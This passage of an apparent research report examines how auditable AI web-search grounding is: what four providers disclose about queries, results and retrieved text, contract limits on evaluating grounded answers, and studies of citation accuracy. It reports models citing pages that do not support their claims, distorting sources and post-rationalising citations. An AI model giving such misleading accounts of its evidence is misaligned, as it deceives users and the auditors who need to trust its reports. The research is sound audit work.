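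With the full list, an auditor can look for pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. If an answer about a drug cites two favourable studies, and the list also includes a regulator's safety warning, the auditor knows that the search found the warning. The list doesn't show whether the model received the relevant part of the warning, or whether it treated it as unimportant, outdated or about a different drug.

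According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the technical reference for the interface, each source in the list consists of only a type and an address, with no title, date, excerpt or rank. The reference also defines a citation's position as the first and last characters of the citation itself, so when a link follows two sentences, the developer has to work out whether it supports both or only the second.

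Some sources aren't web pages. OpenAI draws on live feeds from other companies for sports, weather and financial data, and labels them `oai-sports`, `oai-weather` and `oai-finance` in the list of sources. These labels keep an auditor from looking for a web page that never existed, but they don't identify the company that supplied the data or the values the model received. If an answer gives a share price from `oai-finance`, the developer can compare it with another record of the market, but can't check whether the model copied it correctly from the feed.

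OpenAI does not document any way to get the text of ordinary search results. The interface has a `web_search_call.results` option, but OpenAI describes it only for image searches, where it returns image addresses and related information. Although OpenAI's reference lists the option for requests, its description of a web search record includes no field for results or retrieved text. The option might return more in practice, but an audit process shouldn't depend on undocumented output.

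Developers can influence how much search text the model receives, but they can't see that text. With one setting, they can request a low, medium or high amount of search context, though this doesn't guarantee a specific number of sources. Another setting removes the usual cap on how much the search tool can return during a run, which OpenAI recommends for demanding research and for evaluations that might otherwise stop at the cap. There is also an overall limit of 128,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. A third setting limits the tool to cached or indexed pages rather than live ones. This might make repeated tests more consistent, but OpenAI doesn't promise that the stored pages will stay the same between tests.

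Even the queries are sometimes missing. *Responses API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a response in which 5 of 10 web search actions had sources but no query. The developer wondered whether the sources belonged to the preceding search, but the preceding actions had all finished. Nobody in the thread explained the missing queries.

This is one developer's experience, and ten actions are too few to show reliably how often queries go missing. But OpenAI confirms in its guide that search actions "usually (but not always)" include the queries. The reference lists two optional fields, one for a single query and one for a list, so a program that reads only one of them could also miss queries that are there. When the query really is absent, the developer can't tell whether a bad answer began with a bad search, as it did in the PayPal run.

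### Anthropic returns the results in encrypted form

Anthropic returns more of the evidence chain than the other three companies, but the developer can't read the most important part. In an example from Anthropic's web search guide, a user asks its model Claude when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The response contains the search query, "claude shannon birth date", followed by a Wikipedia result with its address, title and the date the site was last updated, and then the model's answer with its citation. Anthropic returns results by default, whether or not the answer cites them, while OpenAI requires the developer to request them.

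Each result also has an `encrypted_content` field, which holds the result's text in a form that only Anthropic can decrypt. To continue the conversation when the user asks a follow-up question, the developer's program sends the encrypted text back, and Anthropic decrypts it and restores the results to the model's context. If the program has lost or changed the text, Anthropic rejects the request.

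The developer therefore has a copy of the evidence but cannot inspect it. The developer could send it back to the model and ask for the passage that supports a claim, which might help with an investigation. But an outside auditor needs the original words, and the reply would be new text, generated by the system under audit, that may misquote them.

The only page text that the developer can read in the search response is `cited_text`, an excerpt of up to 150 characters from the cited page. This is often too little to check an answer against. In the Shannon example, the answer states that Shannon was born on 30 April 1916 in Petoskey, Michigan. The excerpt contains the date but breaks off in a list of his professions, before any mention of Petoskey. The birthplace may well be on the Wikipedia page, but the developer has to open the page to find out, and it may have changed since the search.

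Anthropic also has a web fetch tool, which retrieves a page from a given address. In the example in Anthropic's guide to server tools, it returns the full text of an article unencrypted. Anthropic's technical reference, *Messages*, also lists an optional field for the time of retrieval. The text and the time together are close to a snapshot of the page. A developer could instruct the model to fetch every page before citing it, though this would mean more text to process. The model might not always comply, and the fetched page can differ from the text in the search result. Even so, the fetched text with its retrieval time is the best record of a web source that any of the four companies offers in the interfaces described here.

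### Code that discards results before the model reads them

With Anthropic's basic search tool, every search result goes into the model's context. Newer versions use the filtering code mentioned earlier, a feature Anthropic calls dynamic filtering. The model's program runs the search and processes the results in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment on Anthropic's servers, and only the program's output goes into the context. The model writes the filter before reading the results, as a person might search a long document for a keyword and read only the matching paragraphs.

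Anthropic introduced the feature on 17 February 2026 and tested it on two benchmarks, BrowseComp and DeepsearchQA. Each BrowseComp question requires finding a single fact that is hard to find online. DeepsearchQA questions have many correct answers, and responses are scored for both accuracy and completeness.

| Benchmark and model | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% |
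| BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepsearchQA, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% |
| DeepsearchQA, Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% |

The average gain is 11 percentage points, and the models used 24% fewer input tokens. Improvements this large make it hard to argue that Anthropic should abandon filtering to get a simpler record. But the tests measured whether the final answers were correct, not what the filters threw away. A program that keeps only paragraphs containing "chief executive" could drop the one that announces a new "CEO". It could also keep a finding and lose the caveat two paragraphs later. Average scores can improve even if the filters make some errors of this kind.

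To diagnose such an error, a developer would need to compare the text before and after filtering, but Anthropic encrypts both. When Claude runs code for other purposes, the response shows the commands and their output in plain text, according to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*. When the code processes web search results, Anthropic uses a special result type that encrypts the output but leaves error messages and the return code, which signals success or failure, readable. The developer may be able to read the filtering program and can see which pages Claude searched, but can't see which passages the program kept.

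Developers can turn dynamic filtering off by setting the tool to direct calls only. The model then receives every result, so the list of results is also the list of what reached the model, although the text remains encrypted. The March 2026 version also lets developers omit searches run inside a completed filtering program from the response. Anthropic offers this option to those who don't need the raw search content. It shortens responses but removes the queries and addresses that an auditor would want. By default, the response includes them.

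The record also depends on where the developer buys access. Anthropic lists dynamic filtering as available through its own API and its platform on Amazon's cloud. Google's managed version of Claude has only the basic search tool, and so do deployments that Microsoft hosts on Azure. The same model can answer the same question from different text, depending on the cloud. Researchers who compare results across clouds need to record the search tool's version as well as the model's name.

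Anthropic's Managed Agents product, in which the company runs the whole agent for the customer, may return less evidence. Web search is on by default, but Anthropic describes it as coming "without max_uses, citations or cache_control". The max_uses setting limits the number of searches, and cache_control concerns the reuse of earlier input to save money. The loss of citations matters most for auditing, because citations link claims to addresses and excerpts. The agent might still mention its sources in its answer, but a program may not be able to extract them as it can from the standard interface.

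### Providers return the text of the developer's own documents

Three of the four companies already return readable retrieved text from material the developer supplied. Google's metadata has a text field for documents in a customer's own collection, but none for web pages. OpenAI's file search can return the text it found and a relevance score from 0 to 1, while its web search record has neither. Anthropic's *Create a Message* specifies that when a developer passes search results to the model, a citation includes the full text of the cited block and its location among the results. Citations from Anthropic's own web search have a short excerpt and an encrypted reference.

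The companies can log retrieved text and attach it to an answer, and they do so when the text belongs to the customer, so the gap in the web record isn't caused by a limitation of language models or the software around them. They probably withhold the text for web searches because of rights in the pages, agreements with search suppliers, or a wish to protect their own search business. However, Anthropic's web fetch tool does return text from other people's websites. A developer who runs the search separately and passes the results to Claude gets much better citations than one who lets Anthropic run it, but needs a search engine that still sells its results.

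The table compares the four web search interfaces with the retired Bing API. It leaves out Anthropic's fetch tool and Managed Agents.

| Record | Bing Web Search API (retired) | Microsoft: Grounding with Bing | Google: Gemini grounding | OpenAI: web search | Anthropic: Claude web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries issued | Written by the developer; Bing's changes shown | Shown | Shown | Usually shown | Shown by default |
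| Ranked results | Ordered list | Not returned | Supporting sources only | Addresses of consulted pages on request; no ranks | Address, title and age of each result; no ranks |
| Text retrieved | Snippets | Not returned | Not returned | Not documented, except for images | Encrypted |
| Text passed to the model after filtering | Assembled by the developer's code | Not returned | Not returned | Not documented | Encrypted |
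| Answer | From the developer's own model, if any | Returned | Returned | Returned | Returned |
| Citations | Made by the developer's program | Address and position in the answer | Address or redirect, site, and supported text in the answer | Address, title and position in the answer | Address, title and up to 150 characters of the page |

The two middle rows matter most for tracing a claim, but they are the emptiest. Developers can try to fill them by downloading the cited pages, but Seo and colleagues failed to retrieve a large share of theirs. Even a successful download gives only the current version of the page and doesn't show which part the model received.

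### When a model's answer looks like search results

Some software hides the difference between raw and agent-mediated access. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that gives developers one set of commands for many AI and search services. Its `search()` command takes a query and returns a list of titles, addresses and snippets, as a raw data API would. LiteLLM's *Grounding with Bing Search (Microsoft Foundry)* explains how to connect that command to Bing grounding. LiteLLM sends the query to a language model in the developer's Foundry project, the model searches, and LiteLLM turns the results the model cited into a list.

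Microsoft doesn't return Bing's results to developers, so this list can contain only what the model cited, but a program that receives it has no obvious reason to treat it differently from the old Bing results. The first entry may not be the page Bing ranked first, and Bing may have returned a missing page that the model didn't cite. The snippets can't come straight from Bing either, and probably contain words from the model's answer. A marketing firm that used the list to track its customers' positions in Bing would instead be measuring which pages the model tends to cite.

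The usual search settings also work differently. In the default mode, LiteLLM applies a five-result limit only after the search, by shortening the list. In the other mode, which uses the paid Bing connection, it passes the number to Bing. Both modes ignore a request to search only certain websites, so a program meant to search only government websites will keep running and accept results from anywhere. LiteLLM documents all of this, but a developer who switches an existing program from another search provider may never read that page.

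LiteLLM also lets developers use this list to supply a second model. In its example, LiteLLM intercepts a web search request from GPT-5 mini and sends it to the Bing grounding tool. A first model then searches and selects the sources, and GPT-5 mini writes its answer from that selection. The developer can log everything that LiteLLM passes to GPT-5 mini, but this log begins after the first model has filtered out pages, even though it will look like a complete record of a search.

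## What do the contracts let developers store, test and publish?

If a developer learns in June that an agent gave a customer a wrong answer in March, they need the March answer, its links and, ideally, the source text to investigate. Auditors have to keep such records, compare them and show them to other people. A contract can forbid each of these steps, even if the interface returns every field an auditor could want. Microsoft and Google both restrict what customers can do with grounded answers. Both now allow more storage than before, but neither makes clear how much testing of the answers it allows.

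The limits on storing, testing and publishing come from the licences under which customers use the services, not from who owns the output. Google Cloud treats grounded answers as the customer's own data, and Microsoft claims no ownership of the output of its Bing tools.

### Storing answers from Bing

The enterprise version of Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (November 2025) covers developers who use Grounding with Bing Search in Microsoft Foundry. They may store output only as far as copyright law permits, and only as an integrated part of their own work product. That work product must not substitute for Bing's service or its output. Microsoft's examples of substitutes include a database of output, an index of its links, and the use of links for crawling or scraping.

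An analyst's memo that quotes three answers with their links fits these conditions well. A log of every answer an agent has given is harder to classify because it is a database of output, though nobody would use it in place of Bing. The ban on substitutes depends on the purpose of the work product, which favours allowing the log, but the developer would still have to argue that the log is part of a work product. The example about crawling creates similar doubt about automated grounding checks, which download the cited pages. In context, the example seems to cover only crawling that helps to replace Bing, but a cautious lawyer might read it more broadly.

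Other clauses affect what an auditor can do with a stored answer:

- Customers can't modify output or create derivative works from it without permission. Keeping an answer intact and writing verdicts beside it is therefore safer than rewriting it as a list of separate claims.
- Customers can't redistribute output, which could be a problem if they want to hand the log to an outside auditor.
- Customers can't build a database that competes with Bing's output. An audit log is unlikely to do so.
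- Customers can't request more data than their application needs to serve its users. Thousands of test questions with no user behind them might exceed that, although Microsoft also licenses calls to "develop, test, and support" the application.

A stricter version of Microsoft's *Terms of Use for Grounding with Bing Search* (2025) applies to customers who access Bing grounding outside an enterprise product. It bans them from copying, storing, caching or archiving any output.

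### Two readings of "evaluate"

Microsoft forbids enterprise customers from using Bing output to "train, evaluate or improve any AI Model". The ban also covers "any new or existing services" that the customer or anyone else may offer. Microsoft doesn't define "evaluate", but it defines an AI model as a computer program trained on data to recognise patterns or make decisions, which includes the model that writes an agent's answers.

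On a narrow reading, the word refers to a stage in building a model, when developers score it on test data. On a broad reading, it refers to any measurement of how well a model or service performs. The two readings lead to different results for common checks:

| Check | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A user opens the links under one answer to see whether a claim is true | Allowed | Probably allowed, since the user is judging a claim and not the model |
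| A developer compares 500 of its agent's answers with the cited pages before release | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A developer uses those scores to choose between two models | Unclear | Forbidden |
| A developer uses Bing-grounded answers as the answer key for testing a new model | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A developer trains a model on the errors the check found | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The clause lists "evaluate" between "train" and "improve", which supports the narrow reading that it covers only model building. The licence to test an application also supports this reading, since it would be odd to let developers test an application but not check whether its answers match their sources. But Microsoft bans training in a separate clause, so it may have meant this one to reach further. The words "any new or existing services" are hard to limit to model building, and the licence to test applies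 only to customers who also comply with this ban. The text doesn't settle the question, and a developer who needs certainty would have to ask Microsoft.

### The old Bing APIs had similar limits

Microsoft imposed these restrictions before it moved developers to agents. Its *Bing Search API Legal Information* (2025), which covered the free and standard tiers in the service's last months, banned using results to "train, evaluate, or improve" services. It also banned copying and storing results, with narrow exceptions. An application could keep a user's results on a device for up to 24 hours, or on a server for up to 21 days so that the user could look back at them. The application had to keep each user's results separate.

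Another exception let developers use the API to find web addresses and copy them into a report for the customer who requested it, provided the report added substantial content of its own. Some rank-tracking firms may have relied on this exception, but it didn't let them keep the rest of the search response, so a long archive of ranked results would have been hard to justify.

Microsoft sold separate tiers to developers who wanted to ground their own language models in search results. Under Microsoft's *Legal Terms for Bing Search APIs, with your LLM* (2025), these developers could use results only for a single query and user, and couldn't store anything or use the results to evaluate any language model. Microsoft could, with 30 days' notice, withdraw the right to use results with a model.

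The table compares these terms with the current ones:

| Microsoft product | What the developer can keep | What the developer can't use results to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Search APIs, standard tiers (retired) | One user's results, for up to 24 hours or 21 days | Any service |
| Bing Search APIs for language models (retired) | Nothing | Any language model or service |
| Bing grounding, non-enterprise | Nothing | Any AI model or service |
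| Bing grounding, enterprise | Output within the developer's own work product | Any AI model or service |
| Web IQ | Summaries and links within internal work product | Any language model or service |

Enterprise customers therefore have broader storage rights than they had under the old API's standard terms. But they can no longer see the text of the search results, because the grounding tool doesn't show it.

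### Web IQ returns text that customers must delete

Microsoft first offered Web IQ, its new source of raw results, only to selected enterprises, but has since opened it to Azure customers everywhere except China. Microsoft's *Powering frontier AI labs, trusted by enterprises* lists small businesses and individuals among the eligible users and gives a price of $7 per 1,000 web searches. Applicants must still describe their intended use, and Microsoft can reject them.

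This makes the product much more accessible to auditors, but the contract removes part of the benefit. Microsoft's terms for Web IQ let a developer keep the retrieved text only until a single request or workflow is complete, and the developer must then delete it immediately. The developer can keep a model's summary in a user's chat history for 30 days, or keep the summary and its links in internal memos, white papers and presentations. An auditor checking a month later would find the summary and its links, but not the text that the model read.

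Customers must also tell Microsoft, within 15 minutes of each response, which results their application cited and which of those links the user followed, unless Microsoft grants a waiver. Microsoft can thus collect a record of citations across many applications, while each customer has to delete the text its own citations refer to.

Microsoft nevertheless invites customers to review supporting passages and "trace your agents' work back to the evidence". It also offers an evaluation harness, a set of tools for measuring how Web IQ performs in their AI workflows. Customers could hardly use the harness if the ban on evaluation covered every measurement, which supports the narrow reading of "evaluate", at least for Web IQ. The terms are undated and still require an "Enterprise Subscription", so Microsoft may have written them before it widened access.

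### Google bans analysis and the collection of links

Google's terms are harder to reconcile with an audit. Google Cloud forbids customers to "analyze, train on, or otherwise learn from" answers that Gemini grounds in Google Search. It also forbids them to extract parts of a response for any purpose other than answering the user's prompt, such as collecting links automatically, building an index from them, or using them to find pages to crawl or scrape.

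An automated grounding check typically reads the links from a response and downloads the pages, which is close to what Google describes. If an application checks an answer before showing it to the user, the developer can argue that the check is part of answering the prompt, but this argument is much weaker for a review of last month's answers. Google also bans changes to grounded answers, so an application that finds one unsupported sentence might have to withhold the whole answer instead of deleting that sentence.

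Google allows customers to keep answers in four situations:

- For up to two years, they can keep answers they have displayed, but only to "evaluate and optimize the display".
- For up to two years, they can keep answers in a user's chat history so that the user can read them again.
- They can keep answers for the minimum time needed to comply with a law or regulation.
- They can let users copy individual answers, but not by automated means or to create a database.

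The first permission might cover checking that each link appears beside the right sentence. Using it to check whether the linked page supports the sentence is harder to justify, because that check concerns content rather than display. The permission does not cover answers from test runs that no user saw. The third permission would help a company that is legally required to keep records, but not one that audits its product voluntarily. Another rule lets customers display an answer only to the user who submitted the prompt. Read literally, it would stop them from showing the answer to an auditor.

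Google keeps its own copies only briefly. Google Cloud stores search queries for up to three days to debug the search service, without linking them to a customer. For the separate Gemini API, Google stores prompts and answers for 30 days.

### A record without its links

Until recently, Google required customers to remove source links from an answer before storing it. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), in force from May of that year, let developers store the text of an answer "excluding Links" for 30 days to evaluate its display, or for six months in chat history. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* had set the same periods and excluded web addresses. The May 2025 definition of links included their titles and labels, so developers couldn't keep the name of a source either.

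Google's sample answer about the weather in Chicago shows the effect:

| Part of the response | Full record | Record under the May 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Three sentences about the weekend | The same three sentences |
| Source for the temperatures | Google weather search | Removed |
| Sources for the chance of rain | Google weather search and weatherbug.com | Removed |
| Search query | "weather in Chicago this weekend" | Unclear whether developers could keep it |

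An auditor with the stripped record could see that the system had forecast a slight chance of rain, but couldn't tell where the forecast came from or whether it had a source.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective from 23 March, extends both periods to two years and drops the words "excluding Links". ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in terms, found the same effective date on the document in October. Developers on the Gemini API can still only store "the text" of an answer, and it's unclear whether this includes the separate fields that hold its sources. Google Cloud's terms are more generous because they refer to the grounded results as a whole, which by definition may contain links.

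Google Cloud doesn't announce the two-year period in its log of contract changes. An entry for 20 November 2025 lists an update to the grounding clause without describing it, so the extension may date from then. The entry for 22 April 2026 describes wider copying and storage rights, but only for customers who use grounding through the Gemini Enterprise app. Those rights are still narrower than the ones developers have through the API. App customers can store answers to comply with the law and let users copy individual answers, but they don't get the two-year permissions, and the ban on analysis still applies to them.

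### Answers grounded in Google Maps

Google also sells grounding in its Maps data, for questions about places and businesses. Customers can keep these answers for 90 days to evaluate and optimise their display, or for six months in chat history. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* let them keep the text for 30 days, so Google has relaxed this rule too.

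The Maps clause has shorter storage periods than the web search clause but lacks its ban on analysing or learning from answers. Google Cloud forbids scraping Maps data, and Google also forbids Gemini API developers to export it or train on it. A developer who checks by hand whether a restaurant's opening hours match its Maps entry therefore faces fewer restrictions than one who checks a web answer, but has to finish sooner. Exporting the data to an outside auditor's database would be much riskier.

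### Publishing test results

Google Cloud gives customers a general right to benchmark its services. Customers can publish the results if they include everything needed to repeat the tests and let Google test the customers' own public products and publish those results. Customers must run the tests themselves, so a company could not use this right to hire an outside auditor. A university with its own account might qualify.

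It's unclear how the benchmarking right fits with the ban on analysing grounded answers. Google explicitly overrides that right for some security products, including one of its cloud firewalls, but not in the grounding clause. This suggests that customers can benchmark grounded answers, though a court might give priority to the more specific ban. Even if customers can run the benchmarks, a full replication file would probably contain answers and links that the grounding clause doesn't let them store or show to others.

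Microsoft's Bing grounding terms contain no comparable right to publish benchmarks. They ban redistributing the output but don't mention scores calculated from it, so a researcher could perhaps publish a table of error rates without the underlying answers. But the researcher would have to evaluate the service to produce the table, and the terms forbid that on the broad reading.

### Enforcement

Microsoft and Google can both suspend customers who break their rules. Microsoft promises to suspend enterprise customers only as far as reasonably necessary, and to give them notice unless it believes it must act at once. It can suspend other Bing grounding customers without notice. Google Cloud can immediately suspend a customer it suspects of reverse-engineering its models or extracting components of its AI services. An auditor who tried to get Gemini to reveal the hidden search text might come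 close to doing this.

No action against an auditor or researcher appears in either company's terms or in Google's change log. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because contracts don't normally list past disputes and a suspended customer may not want to publicise one.

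## Does a citation show which evidence shaped the answer?

A grounding check can show that the cited page backs the claim (citation support), but not that the model relied on the page when it wrote the claim (citation faithfulness). Researchers test support by reading the page. They usually test faithfulness by changing what the model reads, which outsiders can't do with closed search tools.

### The right page for the wrong reason

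*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference by asking for the capital of Germany, which most language models know from training. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is another name for grounding.) A model receives a document that names Berlin as the capital, answers "Berlin" and cites the document. It may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have answered from memory and then found a document that agreed. The output is the same in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation.

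The same thing can happen with two web pages. Suppose a model takes a drug's maximum dose from a blog and cites a regulator's page that gives the same figure. The citation passes a support check. But if the blog changes its figure next month, the model may give the new one, although the regulator's page hasn't changed.

A reader who only wants to know whether the dose is right only needs to check that the cited document supports it. Faithfulness matters to someone who wants to know why a system made a mistake, whether correcting a page will correct the answer, or which publisher contributed to it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on it. It helps to check the last two conditions separately, because a model can also rely on a page and misstate it.

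### How often do cited pages support the claims?

To measure support, researchers typically split an answer into claims, download the cited pages and check whether each claim follows from the page cited for it. A language model usually makes these judgments, and people check a sample. Researchers can do this with a closed tool, subject to the download failures and contract terms described earlier.

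Early audits found that many AI-generated statements lacked full support. Seo and colleagues cite a 2023 audit by Liu, Zhang and Liang, which found that only 51.5% of statements from generative search engines were fully supported. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 audit by Wu and colleagues, in which about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support.

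Seo and colleagues published the largest of the newer audits in May 2026. They used GPT-4o mini, which agreed well with human annotators, to score 761,495 pairs of citing sentence and source on a five-level scale, and counted the two lowest levels as failures. By that standard, 30.6% of citations distorted their source. The rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst of the ten models.

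The judge rated most citations as either fully supported or fabricated, with few in between. The method may explain part of this pattern. Seo and colleagues compared each sentence with their own downloaded copy of the page, so a sound citation would look fabricated if the page had changed or their software had captured only part of it. They call their failure rates lower bounds because many forum pages are missing from the sample. That argument is convincing for their separate measure of unsuitable sources. It is less convincing for fabrication, because models may not misstate forum posts more often than other pages.

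A model can also represent its sources accurately but choose poor ones. Claude Haiku had the lowest distortion rate, but 30.1% of its citations were to types of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but 42.3% distorted the source. When Seo and colleagues asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs that did not support 80–100% of the sentences that cited them.

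Errors add up over a long answer even when the rate per citation is low. Claude Sonnet distorted 13.1% of its citations, but it averaged 12.7 citations per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one distorted source.

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied real use of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users, many with a record of the search results, and also sent 1,000 prompts to newer models through the companies' APIs. They looked for support for each claim in the citation that directly followed it, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in search results that the answer didn't cite:

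- The attached citation supported 30–46% of claims.
- A further substantial share had support only from a page cited elsewhere in the answer.
- For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14–53% of claims had support only from uncited search results.
- At least 15–20% had no support in any of these pages.

Claims without any support were also less accurate. In ChatGPT's answers they scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims backed by the attached citation. Invented links made up only 1–2% of citations, so checking that a link works will miss most errors.

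If an uncited page entails a claim, the model could have taken the claim from that page or learned it in training. Amani and colleagues describe the claims in the third group as relying on uncited search results, but their test can't show that the model used those results.

The measured error rate also depends on how an audit treats partial support. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, checked 4,649 citations to real papers and trial records. The source supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, supported part of it in 46.7%, and didn't support it in 15.9%. The error rate is about 16% if partial support is accepted and about 63% if it counts as an error. When Claude Opus replaced a GLM model as the judge, the share of citations without support fell to 10.6%.

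| Audit | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Statements with full support | 51.5% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o statements without support | About 30% |
| Seo and colleagues, 2026 | Citations that distort their source | 30.6% |
| Amani and colleagues, 2026 | Claims backed by the attached citation | 30–46% |
| *OpenBioRQ*, 2026 | Real citations that fully support the claim | 37.4% |

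These figures show that unsupported citations remained common in 2026. The audits used different questions, units and standards, so their results don't establish whether citations have improved since 2023.

### Pages in the log but not in the answer

Support audits start from the pages an answer cites, whereas *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines the pages an answer leaves out. It analyses 13,929 answers produced in March and April 2025 by eleven search-enabled versions of GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar. The answers come from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same question. The paper's measure, the attribution gap, is the number of pages in the search log for an answer minus the number the answer cites.

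| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers without citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Answers without a logged search | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Expected gap for a typical factual question | 0.18 pages | 3.04 pages | 3.12 pages |

GPT-4o appears to cite nearly everything it used, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI removed most uncited pages from the log. Their evidence is that 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages missing from the log. Consistent with that suspicion, Amani and colleagues later found that ChatGPT cited only 13.3% of its logged search results, and that GPT-5.3 cited 10.6% through the API. OpenAI now lists consulted sources on request, so newer models may appear to cite a smaller share of what they used simply because the log is more complete.

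The 92% figure for Gemini needs similar caution because Strauss and colleagues counted only citations within the text of an answer, whereas Google's API returns its links in a separate metadata object. The count may have missed sources for some of those answers.

The study also assumes that the model read every page in a log and found it relevant, although a model may open none of them, as in the PayPal run. An uncited page may have shaped the answer, repeated something the model already had, or contributed nothing. Strauss and colleagues call the gap "ecosystem exploitation", but a count of uncited pages can't show that a model used them. The study didn't test whether the citations were accurate either.

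One of its results is more robust because it compares models on identical questions. For each additional page in the log, the best versions added about 0.45 citations and the worst about 0.19. This rate varied much more within each company's range of models than between companies, which suggests that providers could credit more pages if they chose to.

### Removing a page, or adding a phrase

Researchers can test whether a page influenced an answer by removing the page and asking the question again. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) expresses this influence as the probability that the model makes a claim with the page present, minus the probability without it. If a model makes the claim in nine of ten runs with the page and in two of ten without it, the page's score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

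A score of zero is harder to interpret. If two pages give the same dose, removing either one may change nothing, because the model can take the figure from the other. The model may also recall the dose from its training. A removal test shows whether the answer needed the page, so a page the model used can still score zero.

Agents that search several times complicate the test, because a page found early can affect later queries. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of ten results at a single step and replays the run from there. Repeating this for every result at every step shows how each page affected the rest of the search.

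Wallat and colleagues added evidence that should have made no difference to Command R+, a model Cohere trained to give grounded answers. After the model had answered a question, they copied a short phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage it hadn't cited, and asked again. The phrase alone supports nothing, so a model that cites by meaning should ignore it. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when the passage was relevant to the question and in 12% when it was random.

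Later work has treated the 57% figure as a general finding, although it is the highest of three results from one model on one set of questions. *The Deterministic Horizon*, for example, applies it to "current attributed RAG systems".

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control run without the phrase. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, even though the Ledger article was still available to it.

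The model followed the added phrase for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on a set of web passages. The control made little difference to these figures, so it doesn't explain why they are so far below 57%. The test that produced the 57% figure also used a different model, phrases, instructions and scoring.

The control did expose a flaw in another version of the test, which adds the phrase to a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. The model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer in 79–90% of cases, but it also did so in 100% of the control runs, so the high rate alone doesn't show a problem. Wallat and colleagues reported 55% for their version of this test without such a control, so that figure is hard to interpret.

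Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. The experiment could reliably detect a difference of about seven percentage points, so they may have improved by less than that.

### Looking inside the model

Even these tests observe only the model's inputs and outputs. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) argue in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that this can't establish faithfulness, and they examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other to see which parts made the model add or drop the citation.

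When the model was asked "What is the capital of Uganda?", one important signal behind its choice to cite was at the word "Uganda", which early parts of the model had matched between the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive signals, so the choice to cite may depend more on matching names than on where the answer came from. Van Dort and Heuss removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations by weakening the parts of the model involved.

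The experiments used one small model, mostly with a single document at a time, and did not trace how the model produced its answer. The result makes a separate citation process plausible, but it doesn't prove that this process is independent of the one that produces the answer, or that larger models work the same way.

The tests require different kinds of access:

| Test | What the tester needs | Possible through a closed search tool? |
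|---|---|---|
| Compare a claim with the cited page | The answer, the citation and the page | Yes, if the page is still available |
| Count uncited pages | A complete search log | Only as far as the provider discloses it |
| Remove a page or add a phrase | Control over the text the model receives | No |
| Copy parts of the internal state | Access to the model's internals | No |

Blocking a website in the tool's settings is a poor substitute for removing a page, because the search may return another page in its place and the model may write different queries. A developer who supplies the search results can run removal tests on a closed model such as Claude, but the findings would apply to how the model handles that text, not to how it behaves with the provider's own search tool.

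### ProvenAI measures three layers

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, built a question-answering system in which they controlled every passage the model received. They argue that transparency has three layers, which an auditor should measure separately:

- Answer correctness: does the answer match the benchmark's answer?
- Citation fidelity: do the titles of the cited documents match those that the benchmark lists as supporting evidence?
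- Resource influence: does removing a document change the answer or its citations?

The system was tested on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions typically require facts from two documents. For each question, the system retrieved ten passages from a collection of 509,300, and a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, wrote an answer with up to two citations. The system answered 53.53% of the questions correctly, and its citation fidelity averaged 71.55%.

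Faizan and Alharthi take the 18-point difference as evidence that a system can find the right sources and still give the wrong answer. That surely happens, but the two scores aren't on the same scale. Citation fidelity gives partial credit, so an answer that cites one right and one wrong document scores 50%, while the correctness check gives no partial credit. It also marks some right answers wrong because their wording is unexpected. And citation fidelity compares only titles, so it doesn't establish citation support. A model can cite the right document for a claim that the document doesn't contain.

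For the influence layer, the system removes one document, generates a new answer and calculates:

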